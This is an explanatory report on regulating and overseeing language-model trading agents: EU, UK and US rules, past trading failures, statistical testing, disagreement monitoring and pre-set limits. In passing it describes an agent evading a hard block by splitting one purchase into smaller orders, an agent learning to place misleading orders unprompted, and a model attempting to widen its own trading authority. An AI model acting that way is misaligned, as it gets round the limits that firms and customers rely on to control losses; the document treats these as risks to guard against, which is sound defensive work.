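Soft warnings rely on a person seeing them. An agent that receives the warning itself and has permission to continue may resubmit the order. It might respond to a hard block by sending ten smaller orders, because it was instructed to complete the purchase. Warnings about an agent's orders should therefore go to a member of staff, and the system needs to count the total across all related orders.

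ESMA already expects firms to apply limits to both the customer's order and the pieces of it sent to exchanges, and to check that the pieces don't add up to more than the original. That check would address the kind of loop that ruined Knight Capital.

When firms set their limits, ESMA wants them to consider the full range of signals that might drive an order, including those from "non-deterministic technologies". Suppose an agent orders about 600 shares in nearly all of 1,000 repeated tests but once orders 40,000. A limit based on the average order would barely reflect the 40,000-share order, which is the most important result. The agent might also place a larger order than any in the tests, so the firm should also base the limit on how much it can afford to lose.

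A firm can meet this duty even if its agent responds differently to the same inputs, because a hard block stops an oversized order whether the cause was a rounding error, a new model or a badly edited prompt.

Firms must test the limits before using them, and again after any incident that suggests they aren't working. ESMA also expects firms to count how often orders trigger each limit. ESMA considers it good practice, where feasible, to adjust limits during the day as markets change, but a firm that does so still needs a fixed cap.

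### Monitoring, kill switches and records

While a firm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor its algorithms. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. Alerts must appear within five seconds. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds, so alerts cannot replace automatic limits.

When a trading system follows a written rule, a monitoring program can calculate what the system should do and report any order that differs. A language-model agent has no single expected order to compare against, so the firm has to choose ranges instead, such as at most ten trades a day or at most 20% of the portfolio in one industry, and investigate when the agent goes outside them.

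Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Cancelling those orders doesn't stop new ones from being sent, which people usually expect a kill switch to do as well. Cancellation would have done little for Knight, because most of its unwanted orders were being executed. A separate article requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and managing the positions it leaves behind, and to review and test those arrangements every year.

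To shut down an agent, a firm should remove its access to the order system, because a prompt telling it to stop trading would rely on the same model that may be malfunctioning. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so two agents that share a model need separate labels.

The rules on records leave a larger gap. A firm's market-abuse surveillance system must be able to replay the firm's orders and transactions. High-frequency firms must keep details of each order for five years, including a code for the algorithm that made the investment decision. But replaying an order means reviewing what the firm sent to the market, not running the decision again. The required details don't include the model's version, its prompt or the news it processed, so a firm could keep all of them and still be unable to find out why its agent bought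 a share.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets its strictest duties for those it classes as "high-risk". Credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance count as high-risk, but trading does not. A system that interacts directly with people may have to disclose that it is AI, but this hardly matters for a fund's internal agent.

ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses can be reviewed every year. CMS argues that adding trading to it would go against regulators' recent preference for existing, largely technology-neutral rules, and could make EU markets less competitive. For now, RTS 6 is the more important law for a trading firm.

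### The UK's review of ten firms

The UK version of the regulation is part of UK law, according to the FCA's glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6*. ESMA's briefing does not apply in the UK, but firms there may find it useful because the underlying rules are similar.

All ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review had adequate pre-trade controls. Most weaknesses were in the work around those controls, including outdated policies, tests that covered too few market conditions, and compliance staff who didn't know enough to challenge the traders. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that two firms had to formally attest to their progress.

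Some of the better practices would also suit language-model agents. A few firms required a senior manager to approve every change to an algorithm, however small. Applied to agents, this rule would avoid arguments about whether a prompt edit was material. Other firms looked for changes that staff had wrongly treated as minor. Requiring approval for every edit could be slow if developers rewrite prompts several times a day, and managers might start approving edits without reading them.

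The UK rules had changed little by December 2026. National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes an October proposal, part of wider reporting reforms, to remove short-selling flags from the records that RTS 6 requires. The proposal would not change the duties on testing, limits and kill switches.

### The US rule puts the broker in charge

The US market access rule applies to brokers that can trade securities directly on an exchange or a similar trading system. They must have controls that limit the financial risk from their own and their customers' orders and help them comply with other regulations. According to *Market Access Rule*, a page by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, firms test these controls periodically, and the chief executive certifies them every year.

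The broker must keep direct control of the checks, so a hedge fund can't switch off its broker's limit even if its own is better. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker, if the customer is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for itself. Even then, the broker with market access keeps overall responsibility.

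RTS 6 covers an algorithm from its first test to its shutdown, while the market access rule focuses on the orders that reach the broker. The broker has to block an order above its limits regardless of who edited the agent's prompt or whether the agent would produce the same order again. But the rule doesn't require a hedge fund to test its agent, and an agent that makes bad trades of a normal size will pass the broker's checks.

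Other US rules fill part of this gap for brokers' own systems. FINRA has published guidance on supervising trading algorithms, and it requires people at brokerage firms to register with it if they design or significantly modify an algorithmic strategy. If a prompt determines what an agent buys, an employee who rewrites the prompt may well be modifying a strategy, even without writing any code.

Mondaq's *FINRA Requests Industry Input On The Future Of Best Execution* (2026) reports that FINRA asked in July how generative AI affects brokers' duty to seek the best available terms for customers. The consultation created no new duty.

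### Agents connected to private customers' accounts

A private investor who connects an agent to a brokerage account has no risk department or compliance staff. In a review of several platforms' terms, Finder's *What happens to your money* found that all of them leave the risk of a bad decision with the customer:

| Service | What the terms say about responsibility | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | The customer assumes all risk, and Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agent | Separately funded account, a notification for each trade |
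| Public Agents | The customer must judge whether the strategy is suitable and check the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi Composer | The customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade | Customer sets the rules and can backtest them |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer takes full responsibility, and outputs may be inaccurate | Separate sub-account, caps on money and trade size |

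These protections differ a lot in strength. A separate account holding $2,000 limits the loss to that amount, provided the agent can't borrow or take on other debts. A notification arrives too late to prevent the trade. SoFi's approach gives the customer a set of rules to test before any trading starts, which mostly avoids the problem of getting different answers to the same question.

Finder also describes Lobstar Wilde, a crypto agent that tried to send a stranger a small tip in February 2026 and instead sent all of its holdings, worth about $250,000. The agent was not connected to a brokerage account. Its instructions included "make no mistakes", but a cap on each payment would have protected its owner better.

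The insurance that covers US brokerage accounts replaces missing assets when a broker fails, but does not cover losses from an agent's bad trades.

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about such services. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether a broker's duties change when the customer uses somebody else's agent, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required any protections, such as funding limits, trade approvals or logs.

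The letter warns that agents' outputs can be "difficult to reproduce", which could matter in a dispute. If a customer asks for ten shares and the agent buys 100, the agent may correctly buy ten when the customer repeats the request a week later. The broker therefore needs a record of the original instruction and the order. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare the two.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post, found no public reply by 13 August, and none had been found by early December. The post adds that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never, so the SEC's silence reveals little about its view.

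The platforms' disclaimers don't settle the legal question, because US securities law does not let a broker escape its legal duties through a contract with a customer. But some duties arise only if the broker recommends a trade, and a broker may argue that it recommended nothing when the customer brought the agent. The market access rule applies in either case to whichever broker sends the order to the exchange, but its limits are meant to stop dangerous orders. An agent that loses $2,000 in 40 ordinary trades would probably never reach them.

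A broker in the EU might find it harder to disclaim responsibility. If customers have direct electronic access, meaning their orders reach the exchange under the broker's trading code, RTS 6 requires the broker to apply its own limits and monitoring. ESMA adds that the broker alone is responsible for compliance if the customer is not a regulated investment firm. Many ordinary retail accounts may not provide direct electronic access, however. ESMA also suggests that a firm executing orders from someone else's algorithm is itself engaged in algorithmic trading, but CMS finds it unclear how that would work in practice.

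### Do AI agents need rules of their own?

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (May 2026), Paul Atkins argued that AI does not require an entirely new regulatory regime. Firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy, and he expects rules that favour today's technology to become outdated. RTS 6 supports that argument because it does not mention AI but still covers a language-model agent that chooses the price of an order.

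US supervisors have kept to this approach. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) reports that examiners will check whether firms meet their existing duties when they use AI. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the head of the SEC's investment management division warning that guidance may come "too limited and too late".

The elmerdata.ai blog objects that Atkins's principle fails when several parties share the work. A broker provides the account, an AI company provides the model, and the customer connects them and writes the instructions, so each could say that someone else deployed the tool. This objection is serious, although it concerns the division of responsibility more than the technology. The same problem could arise with a customer's conventional trading program, but far more people can type a request to an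 agent than can write such a program.

Joseph Hall raises another objection in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asking what could replace proof of intent if no person is behind a market offence. An agent might learn to place misleading orders without being told to, which would make a fraud case difficult. Regulators could still punish the firm for poor controls, as the SEC did with Knight without alleging that anyone meant to disrupt the market. That approach is much weaker against a private customer, who has no duty to maintain such controls.

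Technology-neutral rules seem adequate where they require trading firms to limit orders or stop a system, because those controls work the same way for any model. They are weaker on testing and records, because a firm can follow their wording with one test run and no saved prompts. Supervisors could fix much of the testing problem by issuing guidance that sets out how to test an agent repeatedly and counts its prompt and model version as parts of the algorithm. EU and UK lawmakers would probably have to change the binding rules to make every firm keep the inputs needed to replay a decision.

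## What the failures require of testing, monitoring and human oversight

The rules leave trading firms to decide how often to test an agent, what to watch while it trades and when a person should step in. Past failures are some of the best evidence for making those decisions.

### The failures side by side

| Case | What changed | Can the fault be reproduced? | How fast losses grew | Signal beforehand | Who could have stopped it |
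|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds, 2007 | More competition and borrowing | Only in simulation | About 27% of capital in three days (simulated, 8:1 leverage) | Returns falling for years | Fund managers, by borrowing less |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Buyers left the market | The selling program, yes; the market's response, no | Nearly 5% in three and a half minutes | Buy orders down by half since morning | The seller, with a price or speed limit |
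| Knight Capital, 2012 | An update missed one server | Yes | $10 million a minute | 97 emails | Technology staff, or an automatic limit |
| Merrill Lynch, 2013 (Anadarko) | A trader sent over an hour's worth of sales at once | Yes | $90.24 to one cent in under a minute | Frequent requests to cancel mistaken trades | Risk staff, with tighter limits |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A price feed failed and a trader used the wrong box | Yes | $48 million from 14 minutes of selling | 711 warnings | The trader, or a limit on the whole basket |
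| Two Sigma, 2021–2023 (alleged) | An employee edited live models | Probably, from saved parameters | At least $165 million in under two years | Staff knew of the weakness by 2019 | Managers, by locking the database |
| Bitcoin experiment, 2025 prices | Nothing | Only as a frequency | Runs 25 to 50 points apart after a year | Disagreement between runs | A tester who ran the model more than once |

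Knight, Merrill and Citigroup could have found their faults in advance by testing, because the same order sent through the same system in the same state fails every time. No test could have reproduced the whole Flash Crash, because thousands of other traders would respond differently even if the selling program made the same calculations. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* notes that interactions between algorithms make it hard to isolate any one firm's part in such a crash.

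Whether a person can help depends on how fast losses grow. Managers of the 2007 funds had years to react to falling returns, while Knight's staff had minutes to react to its losses. The New York Fed (2015) was concerned about algorithmic trading partly because a firm's exposures can build up quickly within a day.

Some signal preceded every failure, but the signals look more reliable in hindsight than they were. Order books also thin out on days without a crash, and traders dismiss warnings every day without large losses. Before relying on a signal, a firm needs to know how often it appears when nothing is wrong.

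### One test for a rule, thousands for a model

The rule that buys a share when it closes at least 5% below its 20-day average needs very few tests. If the average is $100, a tester enters closing prices of $95.01, $95.00 and $94.99, and expects the program to buy at the last two. The tester learns nothing by repeating a test the program has passed, because the program will give the same answer until someone changes it or something it depends on.

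A language model can pass a test and fail it the next time, so the tester has to estimate how often it fails. Suppose a failure means buying a share that the client has banned, and the chance of this in each trial is p. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean result, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would have produced a clean result only 5% of the time:

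(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an agent that makes 100 decisions on each of 250 trading days, it gives:

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 2,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 250 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 |
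| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.5 |

To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, a firm needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, the firm needs about 47,000 trials in total. Even an agent that passes might buy a banned share two or three times a year, so the firm still needs a separate program that blocks such orders.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) puts the cost of running a question-answering agent three times at $0.03 to $0.15. At that price, 30,000 trials would cost $300 to $1,500, though an agent that reads long company filings would cost more.

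The harder requirement is that test runs be independent of each other. Mehta started each run afresh, with tools that kept no record of earlier runs. If a trading agent writes notes to itself, its runs are not independent unless the tester resets its memory each time. The choice of situations matters too. Suppose an agent always fails in 1% of all possible situations, and a firm tests it 300 times in each of 100 situations. Even after 30,000 trials, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the tests included none of the situations in which the agent always fails.

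The bound assumes that p stays the same, so drift invalidates it. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 decisions in calm markets and once in 50 in turbulent ones. If every trial uses calm prices, the agent has a 74% chance of passing all 30,000. On its first turbulent day, it has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 decisions. Passing another 30,000 calm trials would halve the bound, but it still wouldn't apply to turbulent markets. A new model version or an edited prompt can also change p, and then the count of trials has to restart.

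A firm can reduce this problem by testing its systems under simulated disaster conditions. Min and Borch describe a 2018 exercise at Tyler Capital, the London firm that trades with machine-learning models. It simulated a disaster in which the firm's strategies built up large positions and set off a market panic while its monitoring was faulty. Staff had to relax some of the firm's controls to make this possible, which was reassuring. A law firm then questioned Tyler about its procedures as a regulator might. The lawyers judged its protections extremely strong, but Tyler tightened some of its monitoring afterwards.

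### Watching the market and watching the model

A firm monitors a written rule by checking whether the rule's assumptions still hold in the market. The 5% rule depends on most falls partly reversing and on the rebound exceeding trading costs. The firm can track both with the drift tests described for the 2007 funds.

A language-model agent depends on the market in the same way, but the firm also has to watch the model itself. It can do this by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ:

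spread = 1 − (number of runs giving the most common answer / total runs)

If four of five runs return "buy" and one returns "hold", the spread is 0.2. A high spread on today's question suggests that the model is uncertain. If the firm repeats a fixed set of old questions every morning, a lasting change in the answers can reveal an update to the model.

Mehta tested how well this kind of disagreement predicts mistakes. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each answered 200 questions ten times, using search tools to combine facts from several documents. When a model took at most two different sequences of steps across the ten runs, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% when it took four or more. Much of this gap arose because hard questions cause both disagreement and mistakes. After allowing for difficulty, the link was weaker for three models and disappeared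 for Claude.

Disagreement was a useful but far from reliable alarm. Given one question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the best measure for each model ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 62–78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking the models how confident they were did little or no better than chance.

Disagreement between runs was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for choosing one. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three agreed raised accuracy from 74–82% to about 88% for three of the models, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, hardly improved.

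A trading firm could similarly skip or shrink a trade when the runs disagree. It should expect to skip some good trades. If a model outputs "buy" 90% of the time, five runs will all agree only 59% of the time. Disagreement may also mean that two trades are equally good, as with the crypto agents that Barton and colleagues tested.

This kind of monitoring misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. In Mehta's tests, 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where its repeated runs followed no more than two different sequences of steps. *GraphACM* (2026), which also studied repeated runs, found that consistent agents succeeded more often but sometimes repeated the same wrong decision, for example in a simulated online shop. Such monitoring also misses drift, because an agent can keep giving the same answer after the market has changed.

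### How much time each kind of oversight leaves

A firm can have a person approve each order, have a person supervise and stop the system when necessary, or have people set limits in advance:

| Arrangement | When a person decides | Time for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each order | Before the order goes out | Until the price moves too far |
| Supervision with power to halt | After trouble starts | Seconds or minutes |
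| Limits set in advance | Before trading begins | Days or weeks |

Zhang (2026) reports approval times from running AllPath, a personal trading agent, with live prices and simulated money from August 2026. Ordinary code checks the agent's written trading rules against the market, and each night a language model reviews the day and proposes changes to the rules. For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve each of these changes. The six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, and the slowest took more than three days because of a weekend.

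That delay is longer than the six and a half hours US exchanges are open each day. It did little harm to proposals made overnight, but an order to buy a share at $95 might make no sense by the time someone approved it. AllPath's approval screen therefore shows both the price when the rule triggered and the current price.

Human approval added a judgment that code could not make. Zhang rejected two of the six proposals, although both had passed every automatic check. The agent had proposed buying semiconductor shares near their current prices after they had risen, and Zhang expected the prices to fall again with the industry's cycle. The paper doesn't report whether they did.

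For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly reviews took effect without approval, usually within two minutes. The agent added 19 rules in that time, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang may have removed some for reasons other than their being wrong. But if the agent had been trading real money, a bad rule could have affected trades for a week before anyone removed it.

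Approvers can also start clicking "yes" out of habit. Zhang approved 11 of the 12 orders that needed consent, which could mean that the orders were good or that Zhang checked them lightly. A firm can test how well approvers check by adding deliberately wrong orders to the queue and blocking them after the decision. By the rule of three, an approver who catches all of 30 such orders might still miss up to about 10% of similar ones.

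Supervising a trading system takes less work than approving each order, but it depends on a person noticing trouble in time. Research on automation in general gives reason to doubt that people will. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes how people who supervise highly reliable systems lose track of what the system is doing and rely on it too much. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of human-factors research, calls the result an automation conundrum, in which supervisors become less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively as the system becomes more reliable. Machine-learning models may make this worse. The University of Copenhagen (2026), introducing a book by Christian Borch based on more than 200 interviews, describes machine-learning trading systems as increasingly opaque even to their designers.

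There is little direct evidence from trading. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which students could trade by hand, use simple trading robots, or do both. They could stop a robot at any time in some sessions but not in others. Price bubbles were as large and frequent as in sessions without robots, and sudden crashes and surges were more common in the early rounds. The researchers had expected robots to keep prices closer to the asset's true value, because people would have to plan ahead.

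In one experiment, students who used robots and also traded by hand earned more than the others. Staying involved may have helped them, but they chose how to trade, so they may have been better traders to begin with. The experiment is also weak evidence about professionals who watch a system for months, when boredom is likely to be a bigger problem.

Overruling a program can also do harm. Many investors sell winning shares too early and keep losing ones too long. In *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2021) tested trading algorithms meant to help with this. An investor who can override such an algorithm can return to the habit.

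Supervisors also depend on what their screens show. In AllPath, four strategies were marked as drafts for days, so the system never checked their stop-losses, the rules for selling after a set fall in price. Every page displayed the strategies as normal. The system also recorded five trades that had never happened, because it treated a broker's reply as a success even when it had no order number. Zhang found both problems by hand. Citigroup's trader had a similar problem in 2022, when a broken price feed made the size of the basket look correct.

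One good rule is to stop trading when nobody can see what the system is doing. Tyler Capital did this after a ship cut its cables, although it still had a slower way to monitor its trading. But the firm took almost half an hour to decide, which would be far too slow if losses were growing as fast as Knight's.

Of the three arrangements, only limits set in advance are fast enough for a failure like Knight's, because people have already made the decisions. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026) recommends a similar division of work for research, in which people decide which risks are unacceptable and how much evidence a strategy needs, and agents search within those boundaries. Many agents available to private investors lack such protection. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined 26 agents that deal in options, which are contracts giving the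 right to buy or sell at a set price. They found that 17 could trade with no mandatory human step, and that only 10 of the 22 able to place orders enforced a limit outside the model.

People can set advance limits badly and then forget them, as Merrill did with its limit of 5 million shares. A sensible firm would use limits for fast failures, supervision for slower ones, and approval for the few decisions that can wait overnight.

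### Letting the model propose and fixed code execute

A firm can also separate the model from the trading by having the model propose a rule that ordinary code carries out. This confines the randomness to the writing of the rule, as in the strategy-writing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, so a tester can go back to pass-or-fail tests of the finished rule.

But the rule's parameters are now fixed, so the rule can go out of date just as the 2007 strategies did. The code will also repeat any mistake in the rule every time it runs. One of AllPath's rules was supposed to stop it from buying more of the chipmaker Nvidia once the shares made up 12% of the portfolio. The rule set the limit at 12, but the system measured 12% as 0.12, so the limit was actually 1,200% of the portfolio, which no purchase could reach. The model detected the error in a nightly review, and Zhang approved the correction.

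The firm could have the model rewrite the rule more often, but each rewrite is another chance for a mistake. Suppose 1% of new rules are bad, and each stays in use until the next rewrite:

| Rewriting | New rules a year | Bad rules a year | Days each bad rule lasts | Bad days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 250 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Monthly | 12 | 0.12 | 21 | 2.5 |

A person can carefully check the 12 rules a year that monthly rewriting produces, but probably not 250. Monthly rewriting doesn't reduce the expected number of bad days, though, and a good rule may be up to a month out of date.

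AllPath fell between the two. In its five weeks without approval, the model made 56 revisions to 20 strategies, roughly one per strategy every two weeks. The automatic checks rejected none of them. They tested only whether a revision was properly formed and based on the latest version of the rule, not whether it was a good idea. The model could change a strategy's trading rules, but the checks very usefully stopped it from changing its own authority to trade without approval.

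Models can also write rules faster than anyone can test them properly. If a model writes 1,000 worthless rules and the firm accepts any that pass a test at the 5% level, about 50 will pass. *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* warns that full automation can multiply false discoveries as easily as useful ones. A firm can reduce the number of false discoveries by reserving some data that the model never sees for a final test. It can also give each accepted rule an expiry date so that someone has to review it.

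Letting a language model write trading rules suits a firm that wants new ideas for trading on prices, but not one that wants an agent to react to the day's news.

### A portfolio agent with three controls

Suppose an agent manages $1 million of shares and cannot borrow or sell short. The firm gives it three controls, all outside the model:

- an order cap, which blocks any order above $20,000;
- a daily loss limit, which stops the agent from trading once the portfolio is $20,000 (2%) below the previous day's close;
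- a kill switch, which cancels its open orders and cuts its access to the broker, and which a supervisor takes ten minutes to use.

| Failure | Order cap | Daily loss limit | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders $600,000 of a share instead of $6,000 | Stops it | Acts only after a loss | Too slow |
| It buys and sells the same share, one order a second | Misses it | Stops it after 17 minutes | Stops it after 10 minutes |
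| Its shares open 6% lower after bad news | Misses it | Acts after a $60,000 loss | Too late |
| It loses 0.1% every day | Misses it | Misses it | Works if someone notices |
| It buys in one run and would hold in another | Misses it | Misses it | Nobody has a reason to use it |
| The price feed freezes while the market falls | Misses it | Misses it | Works if someone checks other prices |

In the second failure, every order is within the cap. If each $20,000 order costs 0.1%, the agent loses $20 a second. It would reach the daily loss limit after 1,000 seconds, but the supervisor can stop it once it has lost $12,000. A limit of 25 purchases a day would reduce the loss to about $1,000, because the agent can't sell shares it doesn't own and would have to stop after 25 purchases and 25 sales.

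That limit should not apply to sales. Selling the whole portfolio in pieces of $20,000 takes 50 orders, so a limit on all orders could stop the firm from selling shares it no longer wanted. For the same reason, AllPath's value limits never block an order that closes an options position.

The slow loss is the most expensive failure in the table if nobody notices it. At 0.1% a day, the portfolio loses about $95,000 in 100 trading days without coming near the daily limit. A second limit, set at a 5% drawdown from the portfolio's highest value, would catch the loss after 52 days. AllPath has a drawdown limit that makes the model's rule changes require approval again instead of stopping all trading. It never triggered, so nobody knows how well it works.

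The firm also has to decide what happens after a loss limit triggers. If the agent only stops trading, it keeps its shares and can lose more. If it sells everything, it may sell at the day's lowest prices and push them down further. Min and Borch warn that one firm's automatic sales can trigger another's, and that nobody can see these orders in advance. Stopping the agent and calling a person is usually better for a portfolio without borrowed money, because no lender can force a sale, but a fund with 8:1 leverage may not have that option.

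The firm needs to measure how much the agent's answers vary from one run to the next, and trade less when they vary widely. To catch a frozen price feed, it can compare prices from two suppliers and stop the agent if the prices differ or stop updating.

Each control also needs regular testing. Every morning, the firm could submit a buy order for $20,001, priced too low to trade if the order cap fails, and check that the cap, rather than another control, rejected it. A similar daily test of AllPath's stop-losses would have revealed the unmonitored strategies on the first day.
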